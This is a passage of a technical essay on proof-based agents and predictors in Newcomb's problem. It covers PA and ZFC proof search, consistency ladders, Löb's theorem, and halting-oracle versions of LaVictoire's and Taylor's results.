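The human plays the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Both reason in general terms about a program too demanding for them to run, and both rely on that program to work out the details of what they do. In the numbers game, the players divide $10, so the human gains what the agent gives up. But when the predictor leaves the box empty in Newcomb's problem, the agent gets $999,000 less and nobody benefits.

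### Agents that defy the prediction

An agent that can compute a prediction about itself could also do the opposite. Philosophers were arguing about such agents before Newcomb's problem was published. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) calls an agent "contrapredictive" if it values surprising the predictor more than the difference between its best and worst options. In Newcomb's problem, the two actions differ by $1,000 once the boxes are in place, so an agent that would pay more than $1,000 to surprise the predictor is contrapredictive.

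Scriven assumes that this agent knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the information implied, say, that the agent will choose the left-hand door, the agent would derive this and choose another door, making the prediction false. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret does not help the predictor, because the agent can derive it independently. Scriven notes that one could easily program a computer to behave this way, and concludes that a deterministic system may be unpredictable even in principle.

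Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor has enough time to finish its calculation, and it occurs only if the agent (the "avoider") has enough time to duplicate that calculation. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts of time lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

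Suppose that the predictor can predict the avoider only by running it, and that the avoider can learn the prediction only by running the predictor. Each also needs a little extra time to act on the result. Each therefore finishes only if it has more time than the other uses, so they can't both finish. If the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, because the avoider never learns what to defy. Otherwise, the predictor can only guess.

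Lewis and Richardson think the Compatibility Premise seems plausible because of an ambiguity. It is true that some predictor has enough time against any given avoider, and that some avoider has enough time against any given predictor. Together, these statements may sound like the claim that a predictor and an avoider can each have enough time against the other, but that doesn't follow. Supposing an avoider with no limit wouldn't help Scriven either, because a predictor could then be unlimited too, and the two would calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

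The same test applies to LaVictoire's predictor, Ω(). Let D() be a program that runs Ω() to the end and returns the other number, 1 or 2. If Ω() found a ZFC proof that D()=1, D() would return 2, and the trace of its run would give a ZFC proof that D()=2. So if ZFC is consistent, Ω() finds no proof that D()=1, and by the same argument none that D()=2. Ω() then returns 2 by default, so D() returns 1 and takes only the opaque box, which is empty. The defiant agent gets $0, less than the simulating agent.

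A proof that D()=1 exists in ZFC, since D() halts, but it is longer than N symbols. A predictor with a high enough limit would find it and predict D() correctly, provided that D() had no more time than before and could not run the improved predictor to the end. Lewis and Richardson likewise attribute the failure to too little calculation, which more time could remedy. A bystander who takes it as an axiom that ZFC is consistent could predict D() in a few lines, without running either program. Scriven also considers such third parties, and replies that they succeed only while the agent doesn't know what they know or doesn't care to defy them.

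*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) similarly distinguishes an observer outside a deterministic universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, from a predictor inside it.

The simulating agent in Newcomb's problem also computes the prediction, but it two-boxes whatever the prediction is, so the predictor can be right by predicting two-boxing. An agent that defied the prediction would make either prediction false. This difference is why LaVictoire's two programs can both finish and reach correct conclusions about each other, while Scriven's predictor and avoider cannot.

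### Limits on mutual prediction

The physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on mutual prediction that does not depend on time. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) compares his impossibility results to the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler account. It defines an "inference device", which can be anything that predicts, observes or remembers, as a pair of functions of the whole history of the universe. X gives the device's setup, including the question put to it, and Y gives its yes-or-no answer. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the quantity have this value?".

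No device can infer everything, since none can correctly answer the question "will your answer be no?". Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices, Alice and Bob, that are independent in the sense that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Two such devices can't each infer the other's answer. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose they could. Then some setup guarantees that Bob correctly answers "is Alice's answer yes?".
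2. Another guarantees that Alice correctly answers "is Bob's answer no?".
3. The devices are independent, so some possible history contains both setups.
4. In that history Bob's answer is the same as Alice's, by step 1, and the opposite of it, by step 2.

The theorem does not depend on physics or computing time, and it would hold even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard model of a computer. It further supports Lewis and Richardson because it shows that if the avoider and the predictor are independent in Wolpert's sense, they cannot both be certain of success, even with unlimited computation.

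LaVictoire's second case is consistent with the theorem, even though the agent works out that Ω()=2 and the predictor works out that A()=2. Each program answers only one fixed question about the other, while Wolpert's devices must be able to answer each question in every combination, including the one in which Alice's answer has to reverse Bob's.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, apply related mathematics to Newcomb's problem itself. They write y for the agent's choice and g for the predictor's guess, and split the joint probability of the two in both possible ways:

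P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y)  
P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g)

In the argument for one-boxing, the predictor fixes P(g | y), how its guess g depends on the agent's choice y, and the agent picks P(y). In the argument for two-boxing, the predictor fixes P(g), and the agent picks a way of choosing that is the same for every guess. The predictor and the agent can't be free to set all of these at once. For example, suppose the agent two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the guess. Its choice then varies independently of the guess, so the guess can't always be right, and the agent has in effect changed the predictor's accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that each argument is correct for a different game, and that the usual statement of the problem doesn't determine which game is meant.

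When the agent and the predictor are programs, their source code determines how the guess depends on the choice, but LaVictoire's two agents reason differently. The agent with stronger axioms proves what the guess will be if it one-boxes, as in the first equation. The agent with more computing power derives the guess on its own and then compares the two actions with the guess held fixed, as in the second equation.

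## The remaining combinations, and what the predictor does when it finds no proof

In each of LaVictoire's two cases, one program has the stronger axioms and the other has the greater computing power. In the two remaining combinations, one program has both advantages. Neither LaVictoire's post nor *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* covers these. This section derives results for them from LaVictoire's definitions. The results are not published theorems, so it shows each step for readers to check.

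Both results depend on what a program does when it finds no proof. In that case, LaVictoire's predictor leaves the box empty and his agent takes both boxes. These defaults don't affect his own two cases, because each program finds a proof to act on in both.

### A predictor with both advantages

Let the agent search PA proofs of at most N symbols, and let the predictor search ZFC proofs of any length, shortest first, until it finds one that proves what the agent will do. An outside observer who accepts that ZFC is consistent can see that the prediction will be right, because the agent A() halts, its execution trace gives a ZFC proof of its output, and a consistent ZFC has no proof of the other output. So if the agent one-boxed, it would get $1,000,000.

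The agent will one-box only if it can prove this. Like the agent with stronger axioms, it can first show that if A()=1, then PA proves A()=1, and so does ZFC. But the predictor acts on the first proof it finds, and if ZFC is inconsistent, it might have a shorter proof of A()=2. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent cannot use ZFC's consistency to rule this out.

The agent also can't easily rule out the faulty proofs that are short enough to matter. The trace of A() is longer than b^N symbols in an alphabet of b symbols, so a faulty proof could be nearly that long and still come first. By Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound, a proof that ZFC has no contradiction within m symbols takes at least m^ε symbols. If b is 2, ε is 1/2 and N is two million, ruling out contradictions of up to b^N symbols takes at least about 2^1,000,000 symbols, and the agent reads only two million.

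The agent's other searches do not help it:

- As in LaVictoire's first case, PA would be inconsistent if it proved that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, or that either action yields a sum that the game never pays for it.
- A proof that one-boxing yields $0 would make the agent one-box and find the box full, with the same consequence for PA.
- A proof that two-boxing yields $1,000 would have to exclude a faulty ZFC proof of A()=1, which is as hard as excluding one of A()=2. If the agent found such a proof anyway, it would two-box.

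The agent therefore takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the payoff is $1,000. One step is not fully proved, because the argument shows only that the agent cannot reuse the reasoning of the first case. For some particular order of checking strings, PA might have another short proof that the right answer comes first, though nothing suggests that it does.

The agent would still not get the million if the predictor searched PA proofs of any length, because PA cannot prove its own consistency either, so the predictor's stronger axioms are not the cause. With the single extra axiom "ZFC is consistent", the agent could complete the proof and one-box.

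### A predictor that looks only for a proof of one-boxing

A small change to the predictor removes the difficulty. This predictor is one-sided, which means that it looks for a proof of only one of the two choices:

```
Ω():
  for each ZFC proof of at most L symbols:
    if it proves "A()=1", return 1
  return 2
```

The predictor needs the limit L because its search for a proof of one-boxing would never end if the agent two-boxed. L must be high enough to allow a proof built from the agent's whole trace, and b^(10N) is ample for large N.

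The agent, still confined to PA proofs of at most N symbols, can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose A()=1.
2. The finished run has a matching PA proof, which can be rewritten as a ZFC proof of at most L symbols.
3. The predictor finds that proof or an earlier one of the same statement, so Ω()=1 and the box is full.
4. The agent takes only the opaque box, so U()=$1,000,000.

The argument doesn't require ZFC to be sound or consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, the predictor would still find a proof of A()=1, and the box would still be full. The argument uses only short expressions for N and L, so it fits within the agent's limit. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff first, for the reasons already given, so it one-boxes and receives $1,000,000.

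A comment on *Predictable Exploration* makes the same point about a predictor that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The agent reasons in PA and deliberately stops early. It may not know whether the predictor's system is sound, but it only has to ensure that the predictor can find a proof that the agent one-boxes.

If ZFC is consistent, both predictors fill the box for the same programs, provided they have enough room to find a proof of the program's choice. In that case ZFC never proves both choices, so the first proof found is a proof of one-boxing exactly when such a proof exists. The predictors would differ only if ZFC were inconsistent, but the agent cannot rule that out, so it earns $1,000 against one and $1,000,000 against the other.

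### An agent with both advantages

Now suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to M symbols and the predictor searches PA proofs of up to N symbols, where M is much larger than N. The predictor again acts on the first proof it finds of either choice and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

Like LaVictoire's simulating agent, this one derives the prediction and two-boxes whatever the prediction is, provided that ZFC is consistent.

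The predictor can't prove that the agent will two-box. To do so, it would have to rule out that the agent finds a ZFC proof of something false, such as that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof of that statement first, so it would one-box if ZFC had a contradiction within its reach. A proof of A()=2 could therefore be extended in a few lines to show that ZFC has no contradiction within about M symbols. By Friedman and Pudlák's bound, such a proof needs about M^ε symbols, which is far more than N when M = b^(10N) and N is large.

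The predictor doesn't find a proof of A()=1 either, because A() returns 2 and PA is consistent. It therefore defaults to leaving the box empty, and the agent receives $1,000. In LaVictoire's second case, the agent can also simulate the predictor, but the predictor does find a proof, because it reasons in ZFC and can prove the agent's system consistent.

### Choosing a default

The agent with both advantages gets only $1,000 because the predictor leaves the box empty by default. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box unless it finds a proof that the agent will two-box. It finds no such proof, so it fills the box. The agent works this out, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

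These two defaults correspond to DUPOC and CUPOD, two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent will cooperate. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's filling the box and the agent's one-boxing both correspond to cooperating.

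Critch and colleagues show that, if the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects and CUPOD never defects against one that cooperates. A predictor built like DUPOC therefore never pays out $1,001,000, though it may leave a one-boxer with nothing. One built like CUPOD always fills the opaque box for a one-boxer, but it may also pay $1,001,000 to an agent whose two-boxing it failed to prove. In their extreme example, CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, and loses, because even a proof of something so simple doesn't fit into 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

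A higher limit does not always help, because the opponent may change with it. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit k, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. In their proof system, swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length, and turns each of these programs into the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every k, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true, but both searches fail, so each program takes its default action.

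A failed search establishes only that φ has no proof within k symbols, and it is not evidence for "not φ". Duclaux and colleagues distinguish this result from the statement that "not φ" has a proof within k symbols and from the statement that the system can prove that φ has none. The system can prove that the search fails by recording it step by step, but that record may be much longer than k symbols.

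Filling the box when the predictor finds no proof does not help an agent that faces a predictor with both advantages. To show that one-boxing leads to a full box, the agent would have to prove that ZFC has no proof of A()=2, which it can't do because that would again require proving that ZFC is consistent. It can prove that two-boxing leads to an empty box, since the trace of a two-boxing run would give the predictor a proof of A()=2. So it two-boxes and gets $1,000, this time because of a proof rather than by default.

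The choice among these rules makes no difference in LaVictoire's own cases. An agent that can prove PA sound can prove that its one-boxing leads to a full box under each rule. A predictor that reasons in ZFC about the simulating agent finds a proof of two-boxing if it looks for one, and cannot find a proof of one-boxing.

### Slepnev on the one-sided predictor

Drescher's original statement of the problem did not mention proofs, so it left these rules open. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, a reader called lackofcheese asked Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2014), which proof the predictor would find first if both choices had valid proofs, and what it would do if neither had one. Slepnev answered that the two proofs can't both be valid, because only one of the statements is true and the predictor's system is sound. He agreed that the case without a proof was underspecified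 and guessed that the predictor should then leave the opaque box empty.

The reader's question about order still matters for some programs. An agent that can compute the prediction may respond to it in four ways: always one-box, always two-box, do what the predictor expects, or do the opposite. The first two ignore the prediction, so it is clear what an accurate predictor should expect of them. For the other two, lackofcheese left the probability that the box is full as an unknown, x for the agent that does what the predictor expects and y for the agent that does the opposite. The agent that does the opposite two-boxes when the box is full and one-boxes when it is empty, so it earns $1,001,000 × y on average. This is more than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing only if y exceeds 1000/1001.

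The predictor's rule determines both unknowns. A defiant agent such as the program D() runs the whole predictor, and the predictor uses its default because it finds no proof about such an agent. So y is 0 if the default is to leave the box empty and 1 if the default is to fill it.

Löb's theorem implies that the conforming agent gets $1,000,000 with a stricter predictor but not with a more generous one, which may be surprising. Let C() be a program that runs Ω() and returns the same value. If the one-sided predictor, the stricter of the two, finds a proof that C()=1, it returns 1, and so C() returns 1. The predictor's system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves C()=1. The predictor finds the proof if its limit is large enough, and C() receives $1,000,000. The more generous predictor fills the box unless it finds a proof that C()=2. If it finds one, C() returns 2, so by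 the same reasoning such a proof exists. The box is empty and C() receives $1,000.

lackofcheese proposed the one-sided predictor as a remedy for the whole problem, comparing it to FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates. The reader argued that a short proof of "if the box is full, the agent one-boxes" should be enough to get the box filled, again by Löb's theorem. This is correct, and C() is an example.

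Slepnev replied that the proof-search agent would still two-box "for the same reason as before". His reply holds for LaVictoire's simulating agent, which has time to follow the one-sided predictor's whole search and two-boxes whether the search succeeds or fails. A proof that it one-boxes would therefore prove something false, and the predictor finds none. This agent does not meet the reader's condition, because it does not one-box when the box is full.

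The one-sided rule helps an agent that cannot rule out a faulty proof of the wrong choice. The simulating agent knows what the search found, so it does not have this problem and does not need to know whether the predictor's system is consistent.

Slepnev added that, to cooperate as FairBot does, the agent would also have to search for one-sided proofs. For example, it could one-box exactly when it proves that the box is full. Such an agent behaves like C() and earns the million, but only by leaving behind $1,000 that it can prove is available. Slepnev also suggested restating the problem along the lines of Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor considers what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. An agent could then no longer cause a paradox by defying the prediction.

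### The four combinations

The table assumes that ZFC is consistent and N is large. For an agent, "any length" can also mean up to a limit M far above N, and for the one-sided predictor it means up to the limit L. Unless the table gives another rule, the predictor acts on the first proof it finds of either choice and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice and payoff | What decides the result |
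|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to N | PA proofs of any length | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | The agent can prove that PA is sound, so it can prove that the prediction will be right. |
| PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to N | Two-boxes, $1,000 | The agent derives the prediction, and the predictor can prove that it will then two-box. |
| PA proofs up to N | ZFC proofs of any length | Two-boxes, $1,000 | The agent cannot exclude a faulty ZFC proof that comes first. |
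| PA proofs up to N | ZFC proofs of any length; fills the box only on a proof of one-boxing | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | The agent can prove that its one-boxing would be provable, and needs nothing more. |
| ZFC proofs of any length | PA proofs up to N | Two-boxes, $1,000 | The agent derives the prediction. The predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. |
| ZFC proofs of any length | PA proofs up to N; fills the box unless it finds a proof of two-boxing | Two-boxes, $1,001,000 | The agent derives the prediction. The predictor finds no proof and fills the box. |

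## The same results with halting oracles

In the finite versions, every argument has to show that some proof is short enough for the program that needs it. Building on an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, LaVictoire also worked out an infinite version in which the agent and the predictor consider proofs of any length. Nobody could build these programs, but the arguments about them are simpler because proof lengths no longer matter.

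Since a search without a length limit may never end, the agent uses a halting oracle, an imagined device that determines whether any program halts. To learn whether ZFC proves a statement, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a proof would ever halt. Slepnev had used an oracle this way in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, partly because he saw the length limit as a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the problem.

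The oracle helps the agent but makes the agent harder to predict. When the agent's searches were finite, PA could prove what the agent did from its execution trace. With the oracle, the agent can search infinitely many proofs, and a failed search of that kind leaves no finite trace. PA can't prove by other means that the search fails, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

### The ladder of consistency axioms

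An obvious remedy is to give the predictor a few more axioms by moving it up the sequence PA+1, PA+2 and so on, where each system adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each system is strictly stronger than the one before it. The idea of extending systems this way comes from Alan Turing. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) explains that anyone who endorses a system's axioms can extend them in a principled way by adding that the system is consistent.

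Taylor studied an agent called "escalating modal UDT". Like the other proof-search agents, it looks for the best outcome first, but it runs its first search in PA, its second in PA+1, its third in PA+2 and so on. The later searches can use the consistency of the earlier systems, which often lets them prove that the earlier searches failed.

With two actions and three possible payoffs, the agent makes at most six searches and never goes beyond PA+5. Even so, a predictor that reasons in PA+100 can fail to predict it, as Taylor showed in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*. This result refuted both parts of a conjecture by LaVictoire: that a predictor with stronger axioms than the agent would always predict it correctly, at least in simple environments, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

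### An agent that PA+100 cannot predict

Taylor's counterexamples use two actions, α and β. In the first, β always pays 5. The other action, α, pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and otherwise pays nothing:

```
U():
  if A()=α:
    if PA+100 proves "A()=β", return 10
    otherwise return 0
  otherwise return 5
```

The agent tries α before β at each payoff, so its searches go as follows:

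1. It looks for a PA proof that α yields 10. If there were one, the agent would take α and, since PA is sound, receive 10. But α pays 10 only if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, which would be false. PA+100 is sound too, so the search fails.
2. It looks for a proof in PA+1 that β yields 10. The agent would act on such a proof and receive 5, so PA+1 would have proved something false. This search fails as well.
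3. It looks for a proof in PA+2 that α yields 5. α never pays 5, so this search fails for the same reason.
4. It looks for a proof in PA+3 that β yields 5. This follows from the source code of U(), so the agent takes β.

The agent has done as well as it could. A program that always took α would receive nothing, because PA+100 would prove that it takes α but not that it takes β.

PA+100, however, does not prove that the agent takes β, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, there would be a finite proof of a contradiction, so PA would prove that PA+100 is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including "A()=β". PA would then prove that α yields 10, so the agent's first search would succeed and the agent would take α.

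PA+100 can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if PA+100 is inconsistent, then A()=α". If it also proved A()=β, it would prove that PA+100 is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. It doesn't prove A()=α either, because that is false, so the predictor has no answer.

A somewhat stronger system, PA+102, does prove A()=β. The agent's first search can succeed only if PA+101 is inconsistent, and PA+102 rules that out. But if the environment uses 102 in place of 100, the same difficulty returns two levels higher.

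### An agent that loses to a constant program

The second counterexample exchanges the payoffs 10 and 0. Now α pays 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes β:

```
U():
  if A()=α:
    if PA+100 proves "A()=β", return 0
    otherwise return 10
  otherwise return 5
```

The agent again starts by looking for a PA proof that α yields 10. If it found one, it would take α, and PA could prove that it does, because a successful search takes finitely many steps. PA would therefore prove that PA+100 does not prove A()=β. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would also prove that PA+100, and therefore PA, is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so the first search fails. The second and third searches fail for the same reasons as before, and the fourth finds that β yields 5.

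This time PA+100 predicts the agent correctly. It needs only the consistency of PA, PA+1 and PA+2 to prove that the first three searches fail. But a program that always takes α receives 10, twice as much as the agent.

The agent loses because it can't prove that the predictor won't make a mistake. The agent that reasons in PA has the same problem with a predictor that has both advantages. If Taylor's agent searched in ZFC instead, its first search would succeed, because ZFC proves that PA+100 is sound and therefore that PA+100 will not predict β for an agent that takes α.

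Consistency axioms do suffice in environments that only run the agent and contain no proofs about it, such as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that copies the agent's output. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a proof-search agent in such an environment does at least as well as any other agent that bases its choice on what is provable, if the proof-search agent's formal system can prove what the other agent would do and what payoff would result. According to a comment on the post, there is always a consistency axiom strong enough to make these proofs possible.

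### Climbing past every finite step

Turing's ladder can continue past the finite steps. One can combine PA+1, PA+2 and all the others into a single system, PA+ω, and then add the axiom that PA+ω is consistent to reach step ω+1. Turing proved that this step is high enough to prove any true statement of the form "every number n has property P", where P can be checked mechanically for each n. The statement that a search for a proof fails has this form, so the theorem may seem to provide the predictor that Taylor's first environment requires.

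The difficulty is that an infinite system's axioms can be described in many ways, and an axiom stating that the system is consistent must use one of these descriptions. For example, a program could list the usual axioms but add "0 = 1" if it ever found a number without property P. If every number has P, the program lists only the usual axioms. But the claim that its list is consistent implies that every number has P, whatever P is. Only someone who already knew this would have reason to accept the axiom. Walsh explains that Turing's proof similarly builds the truth of the statement into the description, and quotes Turing's verdict that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

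### A predictor that knows every true Π1 statement

Taylor suggested giving the predictor all these truths directly. A Π1 statement has the form "every number n has property P", where P can be checked mechanically for each n. "This program never halts" is an example, since it means "for every n, the program is still running after n steps". "ZFC has no proof of φ" is another. PA+Π1 is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom.

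Each axiom on the finite ladder is a true Π1 statement, so PA+Π1 includes PA+n for every n. Logicians studied such systems long before anyone applied them to Newcomb's problem. *Provability Models* (2025) credits Giorgi Japaridze with using them in 1985 to interpret a logic with infinitely many grades of provability. *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (Kolmakov and Beklemishev, 2018) calls a statement "1-provable" in PA if PA+Π1 proves it.

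PA+Π1 corresponds to having a halting oracle. If a program halts, PA proves it from the trace, and if the program runs forever, PA+Π1 has that fact as an axiom. So PA+Π1 settles every question the oracle can answer. Conversely, a halting oracle can tell which Π1 statements are axioms. To test "every number has P", one asks the oracle whether a program that searches for a number without P would halt. A program with the oracle can therefore check any proof in PA+Π1.

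Checking a given proof is easier than deciding whether one exists. A program that searches for a proof in PA+Π1 has to consult the ordinary halting oracle, and it may search forever. Deciding whether it halts takes a second-level oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that can use the ordinary oracle.

No program using the ordinary halting oracle can decide which statements PA+Π1 proves. Kolmakov and Beklemishev note that these statements, called 1-provable, form a Σ2-complete set, so any question about whether an oracle-using program halts can be turned into a question about whether PA+Π1 proves a certain statement. If an oracle-using program could decide what PA+Π1 proves, it could therefore also decide whether any oracle-using program halts. One could then write an oracle-using program that checks whether it will itself halt and does the opposite, which is a contradiction.

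In Taylor's first environment, the agent still takes β, and a predictor that reasons in PA+Π1 predicts this correctly because its axioms now include the fact that the agent's first three searches fail. In the second environment, the better predictor does not make up for the agent's weak axioms. The agent still takes β and receives 5, because PA can't prove that PA+Π1 is consistent, just as it can't prove that PA+100 is.

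### The lemma for oracles

In the finite versions, ZFC proves that an agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. The corresponding lemma for oracles concerns propositional combinations of Π1 statements, meaning statements that one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". For every such combination φ, ZFC proves

φ ↔ □PA+Π1 φ

The agent's action is a combination of this kind. Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC with a halting oracle, and number its searches from 1 to 8 in the usual order, with one-boxing first at each payoff. The odd-numbered searches are then about one-boxing and the even-numbered ones about two-boxing. "Search 1 fails" is a Π1 statement, since it means that no number encodes a ZFC proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. "Search 1 succeeds" is the negation of a Π1 statement. "A()=1" means that the first search to succeed has an odd number, which one can spell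 out as four cases joined by "or". One of them can serve as a concrete φ:

searches 1 and 2 fail, and search 3 succeeds

Suppose first that φ is true. Then "search 1 fails" and "search 2 fails" are true Π1 statements, so they are axioms of PA+Π1. Since search 3 succeeds, a particular number encodes the required proof, and PA can verify this by checking the proof symbol by symbol. PA+Π1 therefore proves φ from these three facts.

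The argument works for any propositional combination of Π1 statements, because every such combination is equivalent to a list of cases joined by "or", where each case joins Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements by "and". If the combination is true, at least one case is true, and PA+Π1 proves that case in the same way it proves φ. ZFC can prove this without determining which case holds or which Π1 statements are true.

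For the converse, suppose PA+Π1 proves φ. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and the same argument covers the additional axioms, since they are all true Π1 statements. So φ is true.

Only the second direction requires axioms stronger than PA. The first doesn't need set theory, since Kolmakov and Beklemishev state a general form of it that is provable in Elementary Arithmetic, a system much weaker than PA. *Topological interpretations of provability logic* (2012) gives the corresponding fact for every higher level, which is that once all true Πn statements are axioms, every true Σn+1 statement is provable. A Σn+1 statement asserts that some number makes a Πn statement true.

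### The two cases with oracles

The agent and the predictor follow the same rules as in the finite versions, with an oracle in place of each search:

| | Agent | Predictor | The lemma applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, halting oracle | PA+Π1, second-level oracle | A() |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA+Π1, second-level oracle | ZFC, halting oracle | Ω() |

Both programs use their oracles only to ask what a formal system proves, so neither has to run the other.

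In the first case, ZFC proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 much as in the finite version. If A()=1, then by the lemma, PA+Π1 proves A()=1 and does not prove A()=2, so the predictor fills the box.

The agent looks for this proof in its third search. The first search fails for the same reason as in the finite version, but it is harder to show that the second fails. Suppose ZFC proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. By the lemma, it also proves that two-boxing leads to an empty box, so it proves that the agent does not two-box. The agent then acts on the first proof and two-boxes. In the finite version, ZFC could verify the whole run and prove A()=2, which is a contradiction. Here the run includes the failure of the first search, and ZFC can't prove that this search fails without proving its own consistency.

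LaVictoire's argument assumes only that ZFC is consistent, but it also needs ZFC not to prove its own inconsistency, which holds if ZFC is sound. If ZFC were consistent but proved "ZFC is inconsistent", it would also prove that every statement is a theorem of ZFC, and hence that search 1 succeeds and A()=1. From A()=1 it would get the spurious proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Search 1 would actually fail and search 2 would succeed, so the agent would take both boxes and receive $1,000.

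Slepnev's post on halting oracles originally contained a similar slip. His agent begins with a rule he calls "playing chicken with the universe", which makes it immediately take any action that its formal system proves it won't take. Slepnev wrote that such a proof would make the system inconsistent. A reader called Misha pointed out that it would only make the system unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post.

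If ZFC is sound, the agent reaches its third search, takes only the opaque box and receives $1,000,000. The predictor proves A()=1 because its axioms include the statements that searches 1 and 2 fail.

In the finite version, the limit N kept the agent from proving its own action in advance. Here incompleteness does, and Slepnev writes that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". If ZFC could prove A()=1, however long the proof, the spurious proof about two-boxing would follow, and the agent would find it in search 2.

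### The agent with the stronger oracle

In the second case, the agent reasons in PA+Π1 and the predictor in ZFC. The lemma no longer applies to A(), because "PA+Π1 has no proof of this" is not a Π1 statement. Checking whether a number encodes a proof in PA+Π1 requires a halting oracle.

The lemma does apply to the predictor. Ω()=1 means that some ZFC proof of A()=1 comes before any ZFC proof of A()=2. If such a proof exists, PA can confirm it by a finite check. If none exists, that fact is a true Π1 statement and so an axiom of PA+Π1. Either way, the agent's formal system proves what the predictor returns.

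ZFC can now prove, as in the finite version, that the agent two-boxes whichever value Ω() returns. The only difference is that the argument in ZFC uses the soundness of PA+Π1, rather than just the consistency of PA, to rule out proofs of payoffs the agent would not receive.

So ZFC proves A()=2 and, if consistent, does not prove A()=1. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent receives $1,000. In this case, it is enough to assume that the predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent.

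In the oracle version, the agent two-boxes even though it knows that the predictor's axioms are consistent. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement, so if it is true, it is an axiom of the agent's system, PA+Π1. In the finite version, the agent could not prove that the predictor's axioms were consistent, which arguably justified two-boxing.

Consistency isn't enough here, because a consistent system can still be wrong about what the agent does. The agent knows that ZFC proves A()=2, but it can't conclude that this is true. If PA+Π1 proved A()=2, it would also prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, since a false premise implies anything. The agent would find that proof in its first search and one-box, so PA+Π1 would have proved something false.

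ZFC also proves that PA+Π1 is consistent, so each system proves the consistency of the other. This is impossible for ordinary systems, whose axioms a program can list, but no program can list the axioms of PA+Π1. PA+Π1 also proves some statements that ZFC doesn't, including the consistency of ZFC. So in the oracle version, ZFC has the stronger axioms only in the sense that it proves PA+Π1 sound.

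### Replacing ZFC with a soundness axiom

The argument uses little of what ZFC can do. LaVictoire points out that one could replace it with PA+Sound(PA), which is PA together with an axiom for each formula φ:

for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)

Walsh calls this list of axioms the "uniform reflection schema". It has the advantage of staying within arithmetic. The label Π1 is ambiguous in a discussion of ZFC because set theorists use it for a different class of statements.

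The axioms are only about PA, so one still has to show that PA+Sound(PA) proves PA+Π1 sound. LaVictoire notes that this step is needed but omits it. Kolmakov and Beklemishev's definition of 1-provability makes the argument short. Suppose PA+Π1 proves φ. The proof uses only finitely many of the additional axioms, and one can combine these into a single true Π1 statement π. PA then proves "if π, then φ". By the soundness axiom, this implication is true, and since π is true, so is φ.

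The agent that trusts its predictor needs even less, because the lemma requires only one axiom beyond PA, namely that PA+Π1 is consistent. Suppose PA+Π1 proves a false propositional combination φ of Π1 statements. Then "not φ" is a true propositional combination of Π1 statements, so PA+Π1 proves it too and is inconsistent. Kolmakov and Beklemishev use the same argument in a more general setting. They also note that the consistency of PA+Π1 is equivalent to a limited form of soundness for PA, namely that whenever PA proves that a search succeeds, the search does succeed.

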